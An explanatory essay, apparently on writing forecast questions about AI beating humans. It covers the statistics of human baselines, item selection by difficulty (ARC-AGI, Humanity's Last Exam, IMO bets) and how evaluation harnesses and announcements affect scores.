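The 66.7% also has a wide margin of error. Safar made the 180 clocks from 36 face designs, with five clocks for each, so the clocks are not independent, just as one person's answers are not. A model that can't read a mirrored dial will probably fail all five clocks with that design. If the clocks were independent, the margin would be about 7 points. If a model always got all five clocks of a design right or all five wrong, the margin would be about 15. The true margin is probably somewhere in between, and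 the AI's score would be below the people's even with the wider one.

That may change soon. The best score rose from 50.6% in March 2026 to 66.7% in September, nearly three points a month. At that rate, AI would reach the human baseline around the middle of 2027, and a baseline from five people would be too rough for us to tell when it did.

### Recruitment, pay and effort

A large sample of the wrong people doesn't show how well an average human does. Testing 10,000 members of a puzzle club would give a very precise estimate, but only for puzzle-club members.

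Some testers select for ability on purpose. For most of its tests, *SuperGLUE* (2019) gave online workers a training round and then kept those who scored at or above the median, so the human baseline excludes roughly the weaker half. It then had five workers answer each question and took the majority's answer. If each of five people is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

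$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 94\%$$

Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so voting improves accuracy less in practice. But an AI that scored 90% could still beat each of the five people and lose to their vote. Voting is a reasonable way to find out what careful people can agree on, and it sets a standard well above the performance of a typical worker.

Low pay and short time limits can lower the human score. SuperGLUE's workers earned $23.75 an hour, but Tedeschi and colleagues found that another team had paid workers $3.60 an hour to set the human score on ReCoRD, one of SuperGLUE's ten tests. They suspect that the low pay partly explains why the best systems score several points higher than people on ReCoRD. They have no experiment to show this, and one would be worth running. Workers on the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, were advised to complete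 five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds per question, including any time spent on the passage. The second version allowed a minute per question.

Unpaid people also vary in how much effort they make. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) re-examines a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with answers that physicians had posted on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. Collins downloaded the answers and found that the physicians' averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, and that one physician had told a worried poster only that the answer was no.

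Physicians on Reddit do write short answers, so the study is a fair test of whether ChatGPT gives better answers than people get there, but not of whether it answers medical questions better than a physician who is trying. As Collins points out, people often compare AI with an ideal doctor when they discuss replacing doctors, and with a hurried one when they measure performance. A forecast question should specify which comparison it uses, and the simplest way is to require testers to pay people for correct answers.

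Participants who work online can now also ask a chatbot. Suppose honest people average 90% at reading clocks, an AI scores 67%, and one participant in five copies the AI's answers. The measured human average is then

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 67 = 85.4\%$$

Copying from an AI pulls the human baseline towards the AI's score, so the gap looks smaller whichever side is ahead. It can also reverse the result if participants copy from a better AI than the one under test. Testing more people online doesn't fix this, because the larger sample will contain the same share of cheats. The most reliable remedy is to watch people take the test, as ARC Prize did when it put its ARC-AGI-2 participants in a conference room. Few researchers seem to filter out bad data afterwards. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues read, 6% described any step to do so.

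### When a small sample is enough

Supervised tests of 100 people cost money, and a handful of people is enough to show whether people or models are ahead when the gap is large. In *DynaPix* (2026), three people watched the start of a video and chose which of four pictures showed what would happen next. On questions about a particular moment in time, they scored 83.3% and the best untrained model scored 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

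For questions about a particular event, though, the same three people are too small a sample to show whether the models are better than an average human. They scored 58.3%, 40.0% and 63.6%, about level with the models or below them. The 95% interval for the average person's score runs from 23%, which is worse than guessing, to 85%.

Testing people on clocks also costs less than the objection suggests. If each person reads 60 clocks at 20 seconds apiece, the test takes 20 minutes. At SuperGLUE's rate of $23.75 an hour, paying 100 people would cost about $800, plus a room and someone to supervise.

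A question writer can combine the two approaches by accepting a small baseline when the gap between AI and human scores is wide and requiring a larger one when it is narrow. With five people and a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on the human average is about 15 points. A five-person baseline can therefore resolve the clock question as No while AI is far behind, but never as Yes, because 15 points above 90.7% is more than 100%.

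The criteria also need a minimum lead. With 100 people, 200 clocks and scores of around 90% and 95%, the combined margin of error is just under four points, so requiring a five-point lead is enough to rule out most lucky wins. But an AI that is truly two points better than people wouldn't count. At the recent rate of progress, the requirement would delay a Yes by about two months, or longer if progress slows near the top of the scale. If people average more than 95%, a five-point lead is impossible, so when they average above 90%, it makes more sense to require the AI to make at most half as many mistakes as people.

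Finally, the criteria have to say how close a reading must be to the correct time. *It's About Time* (2021) accepts a reading if the hour is right and the minute is within one, a tolerance it calls "close to the limit of human readability". Taken literally, that rule rejects 4:00 for a clock that shows 3:59, because the hour is wrong. Measuring the error in minutes around the dial avoids the problem, because the two times are then one minute apart.

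The part of the clock question's criteria that deals with people could then read:

> "The average human" means the mean score of at least 100 adults living in the United States, recruited without regard to how well they read clocks. Each must read at least 60 clocks, drawn at random from the set of at least 200 that the AI reads. Testers must supervise them, allow no phones or AI tools, pay them extra for correct answers, and exclude nobody for a low score. A reading by a person or the AI is correct if it is within one minute of the time shown, measured around the dial. The AI is better than the average human if it scores at least five percentage points above this mean or, where the mean is above 90%, if its error rate is no more than half the human average. If no study meets these conditions by the closing date, the question resolves No when the AI scores at least 15 percentage points below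 a published mean for at least five people on the same clocks, and otherwise the resolver annuls it.

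## How choosing tasks by difficulty changes the result

The clause about people requires each person to read clocks from a set of at least 200, but it lets testers choose the clocks, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose a person and an AI each read 900 out of 1,000 clocks correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If testers keep only the 100 clocks that the AI misread, the AI scores zero and the person scores about 90%. The scores are reversed if testers keep only the 100 that the person misread.

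Real difficulty filters distort the result less than this, because clocks that are hard for an AI to read tend to be hard for people too. The size of the distortion and whom it favours depend on whether test makers drop items that people fail or items that AI systems solve. A question writer can also filter by difficulty without changing the test, by asking only about its hardest item.

### Dropping items that people fail

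ARC Prize's solvability rule keeps an item if at least two people solve it, usually out of about ten. Let $q$ be the item's true solve rate, the share of the whole population that would solve it. If $n$ people try it independently, it passes with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n - nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that nobody solves the task and the chance that exactly one person does. With ten people and a true solve rate of 10%, the formula gives 26%, the same as in the number-guessing example, whether the solvers succeed by luck or by ability.

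The items that pass also look easier than they are. Each needs at least two solvers out of ten, so its measured solve rate can't be below 20%. The average measured rate among those that pass is

$$\frac{q\left(1-(1-q)^{n-1}\right)}{P} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.613}{0.264} \approx 23\%$$

| True solve rate | Chance of passing | Average measured rate of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 21% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
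| 20% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

The difference between 10% and 23% is luck. These items passed because the ten people who tried them happened to include more solvers than usual. If ten new people try the same items, their results average 10% again, because they had no influence on which items passed. This works only if testers keep every item after the retest, since dropping the ones that the new people fail would inflate the solve rate again. Testers who can't run a second round can use some participants to choose the items and the rest to measure the solve rates.

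For a whole benchmark, the inflation is usually small. Suppose the true solve rates of the candidate items are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. The items that pass have a measured average of 60%, but new people would average about 58% on them. Most of the ten-point rise is real, because the rule removed hard items. Less than two points are due to luck, so a bar set at the mean score is only slightly too high.

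Selecting items by difficulty has a larger effect on the claim that "humans solve 100%". If ten new people tried each of the items that passed, only about 92% of the items would have two solvers again. An AI that scored 95% would be below the first panel's result but above the second's, even though the items and the population were the same.

The number of people who try each item matters too. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2. If a test requires at least two people to solve an item and only two try it, both must succeed. An item that half of people can solve then passes a quarter of the time, and when it passes, its measured solve rate is 100%. If 1,000 people try, an item that only one person in a hundred can solve will almost certainly pass. The requirement therefore reveals little about an item's difficulty unless the test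 maker also publishes how many people tried it.

*H-ARC* avoids this kind of luck because its participants had no part in choosing the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles they attempted. About ten people tried each puzzle, and more than 90% of the puzzles had at least three solvers, so most were within reach of ordinary people without any filter. The candidates for ARC-AGI-2 were more mixed. More than 300 of them had fewer than two solvers, according to the outside reanalysis that put the human average at about 53%. With so many hard candidates, some of the puzzles that passed probably did so by luck.

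Other items have a low solve rate because they are ill-posed, meaning that several answers are reasonable but the test maker accepts only one. On a clock whose two hands look the same, 12:05 and 1:00 are almost identical. If everyone picks one of the two readings at random, the solve rate is 50%, and the clock passes the two-of-ten rule 99% of the time. If a tenth of the clocks are like this, even a perfect reader, human or AI, averages only 95%.

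Allowing two answers, as ARC Prize does, helps when there are two reasonable answers but not when there are four. Testers can also check the wrong answers for signs that an item is ill-posed. If half the participants say 12:05 and the other half say 1:00, the picture is probably flawed. If the wrong answers are scattered around the dial, the clock is more likely hard to read.

### Dropping items that AI systems solve

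Adversarial selection means keeping the test items that AI systems get wrong. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with pictures, is a strict example. Its makers started with 68,214 questions and ran four AI models over them in turn, dropping the questions that each model solved. Because only questions that all four had failed remained, the models' score on the final benchmark was zero in that run, however capable they were.

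The best-known adversarially selected test is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how they screened the questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, they had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no picture. A question with a written answer had to defeat every model. A multiple-choice question could survive one correct answer, since a model might have guessed. (The paper's main text gives a different rule, that the models had to do worse on average than random guessing.)

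Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to expert reviewers. So about four attempts in five ended because the models did too well, though some attempts may have been new versions of the same question. Without the screening, the same models would have scored much higher.

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call these low scores "partially by design". The models still score above zero because a model doesn't always give the same answer to a question. Suppose each of four models has a 20% chance of solving a question on each try. All four fail it with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%, but each still has a 20% chance of solving it on the next try. The same kind of luck makes hard items look easier under a solvability rule, but here it makes the models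 look worse than they are.

Models that weren't used in the screening offer a partial check on how much of the difficulty came from it, because the contributors didn't choose questions to defeat them. xAI's Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%, about the same as the models in the screening. This suggests that the questions were generally hard for AI systems of that time, but it isn't conclusive, since models with similar training data make similar mistakes.

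OpenAI's o3-mini achieved the best result in the paper, scoring 13.4% in early 2025 on the text-only questions, which make up 86% of the exam. On 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By August, Claude Fable 5 was in first place with 55.5% on *All evaluations*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The text-only restriction hardly affects the comparison, because the scores of models that took both versions in 2025 differed by at most 0.4 points.

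The name "Humanity's Last Exam" can now refer to more than one set of questions. In September 2026 the exam's makers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on it. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses the subset for its main index. A forecast question about "the top score on Humanity's Last Exam" could therefore be resolved with either the 55.5% from the original exam or the 80.2% from the subset, although part of that gap may be due to the newer model used for the higher score.

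None of these scores shows whether AI is better than an average person. One exam question is how many tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and most of the questions need graduate-level knowledge. About 24% are multiple-choice with at least five options, so someone who guessed at random on those and left the rest blank would score at most about 5%. An average adult would probably do little better, and o1 may well have passed that mark when the exam came out. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) explains that the aim was to find out what AI could not do, not to stump people. A low score was evidence of a gap between AI and specialists answering questions in their own fields.

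Even the specialists' score is uncertain. Live Science puts it at around 90%, which is hard to reconcile with audits by Phan and colleagues. Expert reviewers in those audits disagreed with the official answer to an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. If the reviewers were always right, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

Adversarial selection makes wrong official answers more common, because a model that answers such a question correctly gets marked wrong. Suppose 2% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 90% of the others. After the screening, the share of faulty questions is

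$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 17\%$$

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could easily miss errors because they didn't have to check an official solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The audits found about 18% disagreement in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues reply that disagreement doesn't prove an error, because some answers depend on a contributor's own experiments or on an old paper that only one reviewer knew. That is fair, but it means outsiders can't easily tell a very hard question from one with a wrong answer.

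A test maker can combine adversarial selection with tasks that ordinary people can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple prompts, such as asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam. They kept a prompt as a starting point only if people could easily solve it without expertise, a leading AI's failure would look absurd, and at least one of five models made at least one mistake in four tries. The final test has 544 prompts, in groups of four related ones.

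The best five models score 96% to 98% on the test because the filter was weak. A prompt that each model gets wrong one time in twenty has a 64% chance of causing at least one mistake in twenty tries. The top models average a lower 85.8% on a measure that requires consistent success across repeated runs and related prompts. Leading models can therefore start below 10% or above 95% on a test described as "made of questions that AI gets wrong", depending on how many failures its makers required.

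### Asking only about the hardest item

A bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows how a question's wording can select tasks by difficulty. In this yearly contest, some of the world's best school-age mathematicians spend two days on six problems worth seven points each, so the human standard is far above what an average person could reach. Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out predictions that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both AI safety researchers, had made about when an AI would do well in the contest.

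| | Gold medal | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to do | Score enough for gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest | Solve the single hardest problem at one of those contests |
| Conditions | The AI must exist before the contest and keep to its time limits | The same |
| Christiano's probability | Below 8% | Below 4% |
| Yudkowsky's probability | Above 16% | None given |

"Hardest problem" meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. Otherwise, it meant problem 6. Christiano would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

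In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Math Olympiad, the minimum for gold. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. Problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception applied and it counted as the hardest. The gold prediction came true, but on these results the hardest-problem prediction did not. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved Yes that December, after Christiano confirmed the result.

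If we take Christiano's limits as his forecasts, his Brier score is 0.85 on the gold medal and 0.002 on the hardest problem. He looks badly wrong about AI and mathematics or almost perfectly right depending on which question a reader looks up, even though the same two performances settled both.

In the 2024 contest, the hardest problem depended on the definition used. Contestants found problem 6 hardest, and only five of them solved it. Christiano's rule picked problem 3, because that problem was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. A Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level, although it took much longer than contestants are allowed. It solved problem 6 but not problem 3, so it would have failed Christiano's test even without the time limit.

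Christiano wrote the exceptions because he wanted a problem that was hard for machines. Commenters on his post doubted that his rule would select one. One pointed out that problem 3 from 2005 has a one-line proof if a program can search for the right sum of squares, and thought AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win the gold medal. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought the gold medal was much more likely. He argued that a program specialized in a few types of problem might have scored 35 points in 2015 without being able to attempt that year's problem 6. The 2025 results fit the second commenter's view better, though the systems that won gold were more general than the program he described.

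In his replies, Christiano suggested asking someone who hasn't seen any AI results which problem looks hardest for a machine. This rule is better because it selects for the kind of difficulty the bet was about, though it still relies on one person's judgement.

Question writers might prefer to pick the hardest items by their measured solve rates, but luck would again affect which items they pick. Suppose ten people read each of 200 clocks, and every clock has a true solve rate of 90%. By chance, about 14 of the clocks will have a measured rate of 70% or less, with an average of about 68%. An AI with an 80% chance of reading each clock correctly would appear to beat people on these "hard" clocks, although it is ten points worse than people on every clock. Retesting those clocks with new people would correct this too.

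### Why testers filter at all

An unfiltered test can also mislead. Suppose people and an AI both always read 180 of 200 clocks correctly, but on the other 20 clocks people score 80% and the AI scores 40%. The overall scores are 98% and 94%. Including the easy clocks shrinks a 40-point gap to four points, which testers could easily mistake for chance.

Comparing error rates instead of scores avoids most of this problem. The AI misreads 6% of all 200 clocks and people misread 2%, the same three-to-one ratio as on the 20 hard clocks alone. The clause about people already uses error rates when people average above 90%. However, people misread only four of the 200 clocks, so the result could depend on one or two of them. A larger set fixes this without anyone choosing clocks by difficulty.

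Faulty items do more damage. Suppose people misread 5% of sound clocks and the AI misreads 1%, but eight of the 200 clocks have the wrong time in the answer key, so every correct reading of them counts as a mistake. The measured error rates are

$$0.96 \times 5\% + 4\% = 8.8\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.96 \times 1\% + 4\% \approx 5.0\%$$

With the eight bad clocks included, the AI appears to make more than half as many mistakes as people, and its lead is under five points. It therefore fails the clause's test, which changes the answer from Yes to No, even though it really makes a fifth as many mistakes as people.

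So testers should remove faulty items, but they shouldn't use anyone's score to find them. *KMMMU* uses AI models only to select hard questions, and relies on source documents and human checkers to establish that a question is sound. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a riskier method for QuestBench, a benchmark that came out of a taught course. Its makers drop questions that a model answers easily, and also questions on which no model makes a meaningful attempt, because these might be ill-defined. Some probably are, but the second rule would also drop tasks that people can do and AI can't begin, and a comparison with people most needs to include those tasks.

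QuestBench also drops a question if its reviewers still disagree after a revision. For clocks, this could work as a hidden difficulty filter, because people reading the time independently will disagree most often about hard-to-read clocks. It is safer to tell the checkers the recorded time and ask only whether the picture fits that time and no other.

The part of the clock question's criteria that deals with items could then read:

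> The test set is at least 200 photographs of different analogue clocks and watches, or at least 1,000 if a trial shows that people misread fewer than one in twenty. Testers must draw them at random from a larger collection that nobody selected by how well people or AI systems read the clocks. The only task is to give the hour and minute. Before any person or AI system takes the test, two checkers who know the recorded time must look at each photograph. Testers remove it if both checkers find that it shows an impossible time, fits more than one time or has the wrong time recorded. They must publish how many they removed and why. Nobody may add or remove clocks because of how people or an AI system did on them. Every remaining clock counts equally, and a result on only part of the set does not count.

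## What "designed" can refer to

The criteria for the clock question cover the people and the clocks, but they don't yet specify which AI systems count. Many forecast questions ask when someone will have "designed" or "devised" a system that beats people. Either word may seem to exclude systems or harnesses built specially for the task. It can also describe the test instead of the AI, or imply that a system only has to exist, even if nobody outside the company that built it has seen it work.

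### Systems built for one task

Excluding systems built only to read clocks requires a rule that separates them from general ones. The best-known attempt at such a rule is on Metaculus. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a weakly general AI system. By October 2025, about 1,700 people had made forecasts, and the estimate was 17 October 2027.

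An early version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell an AI from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret.
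- Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one item on the list.

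The rule doesn't exclude a single model trained for the whole list. A company could take a large language model and train it further on SAT maths, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The same network would perform every task and could discuss its work, so it would count as unified. A defender of the rule could reply that a network able to do such different things could probably do many others. That is plausible if the abilities come from general training, but less so if the company trained the network separately for each task.

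The limit on SAT exams deals with special training more directly, but it is hard to check. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet that all current language models had SAT questions somewhere in their training data, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. If so, a model could get full marks on the SAT and still not qualify. Metaculus has since dropped "Artificial General Intelligence" from the question's title, and a later version of the criteria also drops it from the definition but keeps the SAT limit.

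Using new test items is a simpler protection. A commenter on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* expected that an AI trained after a contest wouldn't count, because its training data could include the problems and answers. Checking this only requires comparing the training date with the contest date, whereas checking the SAT limit requires searching a company's training data. For clocks, testers can use unpublished photographs.

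A developer can train a model on thousands of other clocks even if the test uses new photographs. But any large general model was probably trained on many pictures of clocks, and its developer may well add more after a poor result on ClockBench. If extra clock pictures disqualified a model, hardly anyone could prove that theirs was eligible. Judging eligibility by the product's purpose is more practical, and would exclude products sold mainly for reading clocks and general models adapted for that task.

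### One model in two harnesses

A general model can still get a lot of help from its harness. A run through one of ARC-AGI-3's games can take hundreds of actions, and the harness controls what remains in the model's context when it chooses the next action.

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's provider. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations by replacing earlier material with a summary.

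ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. These are the results on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

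Astra's worst result in the Provider Adapter harness is 34 points above its best in the Standard harness. The twelve runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and the Provider Adapter run was cheaper at every effort level. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness but hardly any in the Provider Adapter harness. Strangely, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but it could be because a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

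OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to the problem two months earlier. It reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, played in ARC Prize's harness, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

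When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. Changing the harness therefore cut Sol's gap with the average tester from about 35 points to 10, without changing the model.

If 48% is the bar, Astra beats the average tester at all six effort levels in the Provider Adapter harness, but only at the top three in the Standard harness. The comparison is rough because the 48% comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from hidden ones, and it's unclear which set is harder. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its paper introducing the benchmark, but now describes them as harder in its testing policy. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the main leaderboard,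 which fits the paper better.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. A footnote says that OpenAI's harness changes two settings and that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". But as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is a gain of 55 points instead of 92.

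### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. If each company used its own harness, the ranking would partly measure how good the companies were at building harnesses. A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

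OpenAI replies that a poor interface hides what a model can do. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A harness that discards that reasoning tests a model under conditions that don't occur in OpenAI's own products.

According to the company blog Noqta, François Chollet would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general-purpose settings that are open to every customer. This distinction deals with most of the disagreement, because it allows retained reasoning and compaction but not the handmade harness. TNW still objects that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model. The objection seems weak, because TNW also accepts that any developer can turn on the same features.

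Which harness is better depends on what is being compared. The Standard harness is useful for ranking models against one another because every model gets the same interface. A comparison between AI and people is better made with the Provider Adapter harness, which is closer to the conditions of the human participants, who could remember their plans between key presses. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too. That may be a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but a system could be better than an average person at the games without meeting it.

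A question writer can avoid the issue by setting a low enough threshold. Astra's best scores in both harnesses meet the 50% threshold in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* If the threshold were 75%, the answer would depend on the harness.

Astra's results also show that a rule against special tools has to specify who may not build them. In a separate test, ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another that modelled the patrols. These tools were as specialized as any an engineer might have supplied, but Astra decided which ones to build during the test. ARC Prize warns that the human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so the result measures Astra together with its tools.

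### The rule against unfair advantages

The Manifold market *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* is about RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks. It allows the AI any harness or tools as long as there is "no systematic unfair advantage" over the human participants. For example, internet access would be unfair if the humans didn't have it.

The market allows PASS@k, in which software grades $k$ answers from the AI and keeps the best. This would normally favor the AI, but people taking RE-Bench could also see measures of how well their solutions performed, such as how fast a program ran.

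On clocks, the same technique would be unfair. If an AI has an even chance of reading a clock correctly on each try, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries is right is

$$1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

Someone with the answer key could pick the correct reading almost every time, but people reading clocks never find out which of their guesses is right. Taking the AI's most frequent reading doesn't require the answer key, and a person could also look at a clock several times before answering.

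The RE-Bench market limits cost too. An AI may not use more computing power than the wages of a person doing the same task to the same level would buy. Astra would fail this rule on ARC-AGI-3. Its cheapest run works out at about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game they attempted and $5 for each game they finished. If people finish 42% of the games they try, as they did on the public set, the cost of one finished game is

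$$\frac{12.78}{0.42} + 5 \approx \$35$$

Astra cost about nine times as much. (All twelve of its runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy, so a question that applied the policy strictly would have had to ignore both 62.7% and 99.9%.)

A cost limit would be tight for clocks. A person who earns $23.75 an hour and takes 20 seconds per clock costs about 13 cents a clock. At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens (the units of text that OpenAI charges for), 13 cents buys about 2,600 tokens, which is perhaps enough for one careful reading but not ten. A cost limit makes sense for a question about whether AI will replace paid researchers, but the clock question is about ability, so its criteria can leave cost out.

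The difference between ARC Prize's two harnesses hardly matters for clocks either, because each photograph is a separate item and there is little to remember. A clock harness would more likely help by enlarging the dial, which people should be able to do too.

### Tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI

"Designed" can also describe the test, as in the claim that AI still fails a test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Only testing people and AI systems can establish whether the test achieves what its designer intended.

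The early version of the Metaculus question describes its four tasks as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". But about three-quarters of students score below the 75th percentile on the SAT's maths section, and many graduates who haven't studied maths for years would probably score below it too. A harder Metaculus question requires only that the tasks be "completable by at least some humans", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors that question. This requirement is closer to the second view of the human bar and much easier to defend.

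Designers can also be wrong about AI. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, its designers at ARC Prize had watched hundreds of people and many AI systems play, and they expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems could finish. Six months after the launch, Astra at max effort in the Provider Adapter harness used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which leading systems play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

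A test designed to measure differences between people has the opposite problem. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* points out that ChatGPT would score well above the human average of 100 on an IQ test because language models are good at written tests, but it doesn't treat this as evidence that ChatGPT is more intelligent than most people.

A question also needs to say when a test was hard for AI. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% in March 2026 and 99.9% in September. A question about whether the leading AI of 2027 would fail "a test designed to be hard for AI" would still cover ARC-AGI-3, though it is no longer hard for a system like Astra. The question writer could instead require that at least 80% of a new sample of people pass the test and that no AI system had scored above 20% on it by a stated day.

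### Designed, demonstrated, announced or released

A system may have an ability before anyone demonstrates it. One Metaculus question resolves on the date when there is an AI that "could (if it chose to!)" build, when asked, a programming system that can write from scratch a deep-learning system that transcribes human speech.

Some commenters argued that existing AI already met this condition. Public collections of recorded speech exist, and a coding model can write a standard training script in under a hundred lines. Training the intermediate programming system would be expensive, but the criteria don't limit cost. Others may have taken "from scratch" to require a new kind of network rather than a copy of a known design. The question's background section is about self-improving AI, which fits the stricter reading, but the criteria don't mention improvement. Nobody has to make the request,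 so there may never be a result that settles the matter.

Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* treats "could" more explicitly. If no AI beats the Metaculus community in time and no clear negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025, the market resolves to its creator's probability that an existing AI could have done it with four months of one engineer's work. The creator promised not to trade. One trader agreed that this was possible in principle but bought No because he doubted that anyone would do it in practice. Under the fallback rule, he could lose money even if no one did.

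The early version of the "weakly general AI" question accepts either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. Developers know their systems best, but they also have a product to sell. A trader on Manifold's "weak AGI" market objected to the market's reliance on industry experts, comparing it to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

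The resolution date can also be earlier than the evidence that a system qualifies. Under the Metaculus rules, the question resolves to the day when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. If a company first describes a system in March and a test in October shows that it qualifies, the question resolves to March. A forecast made in June that it would take at least another year would be wrong, because the resolution date had already passed.

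Announcements can change too. According to TNW, a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five published figures had changed. One measure of how often Astra made false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. The draft that OpenAI sent to the press gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, the result at max effort, but the published post used the better result at high effort. A question that relies on a developer's page should at least specify a date and an archived copy.

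A company may also finish a system and never release it. Suppose a model reads clocks better than people, but its developer withholds it because it did badly on safety tests. A question about what AI can do should arguably resolve Yes, while one about what people can use should not. A forecaster on the second question would have to predict the developer's safety decisions as well as how well the model reads clocks.

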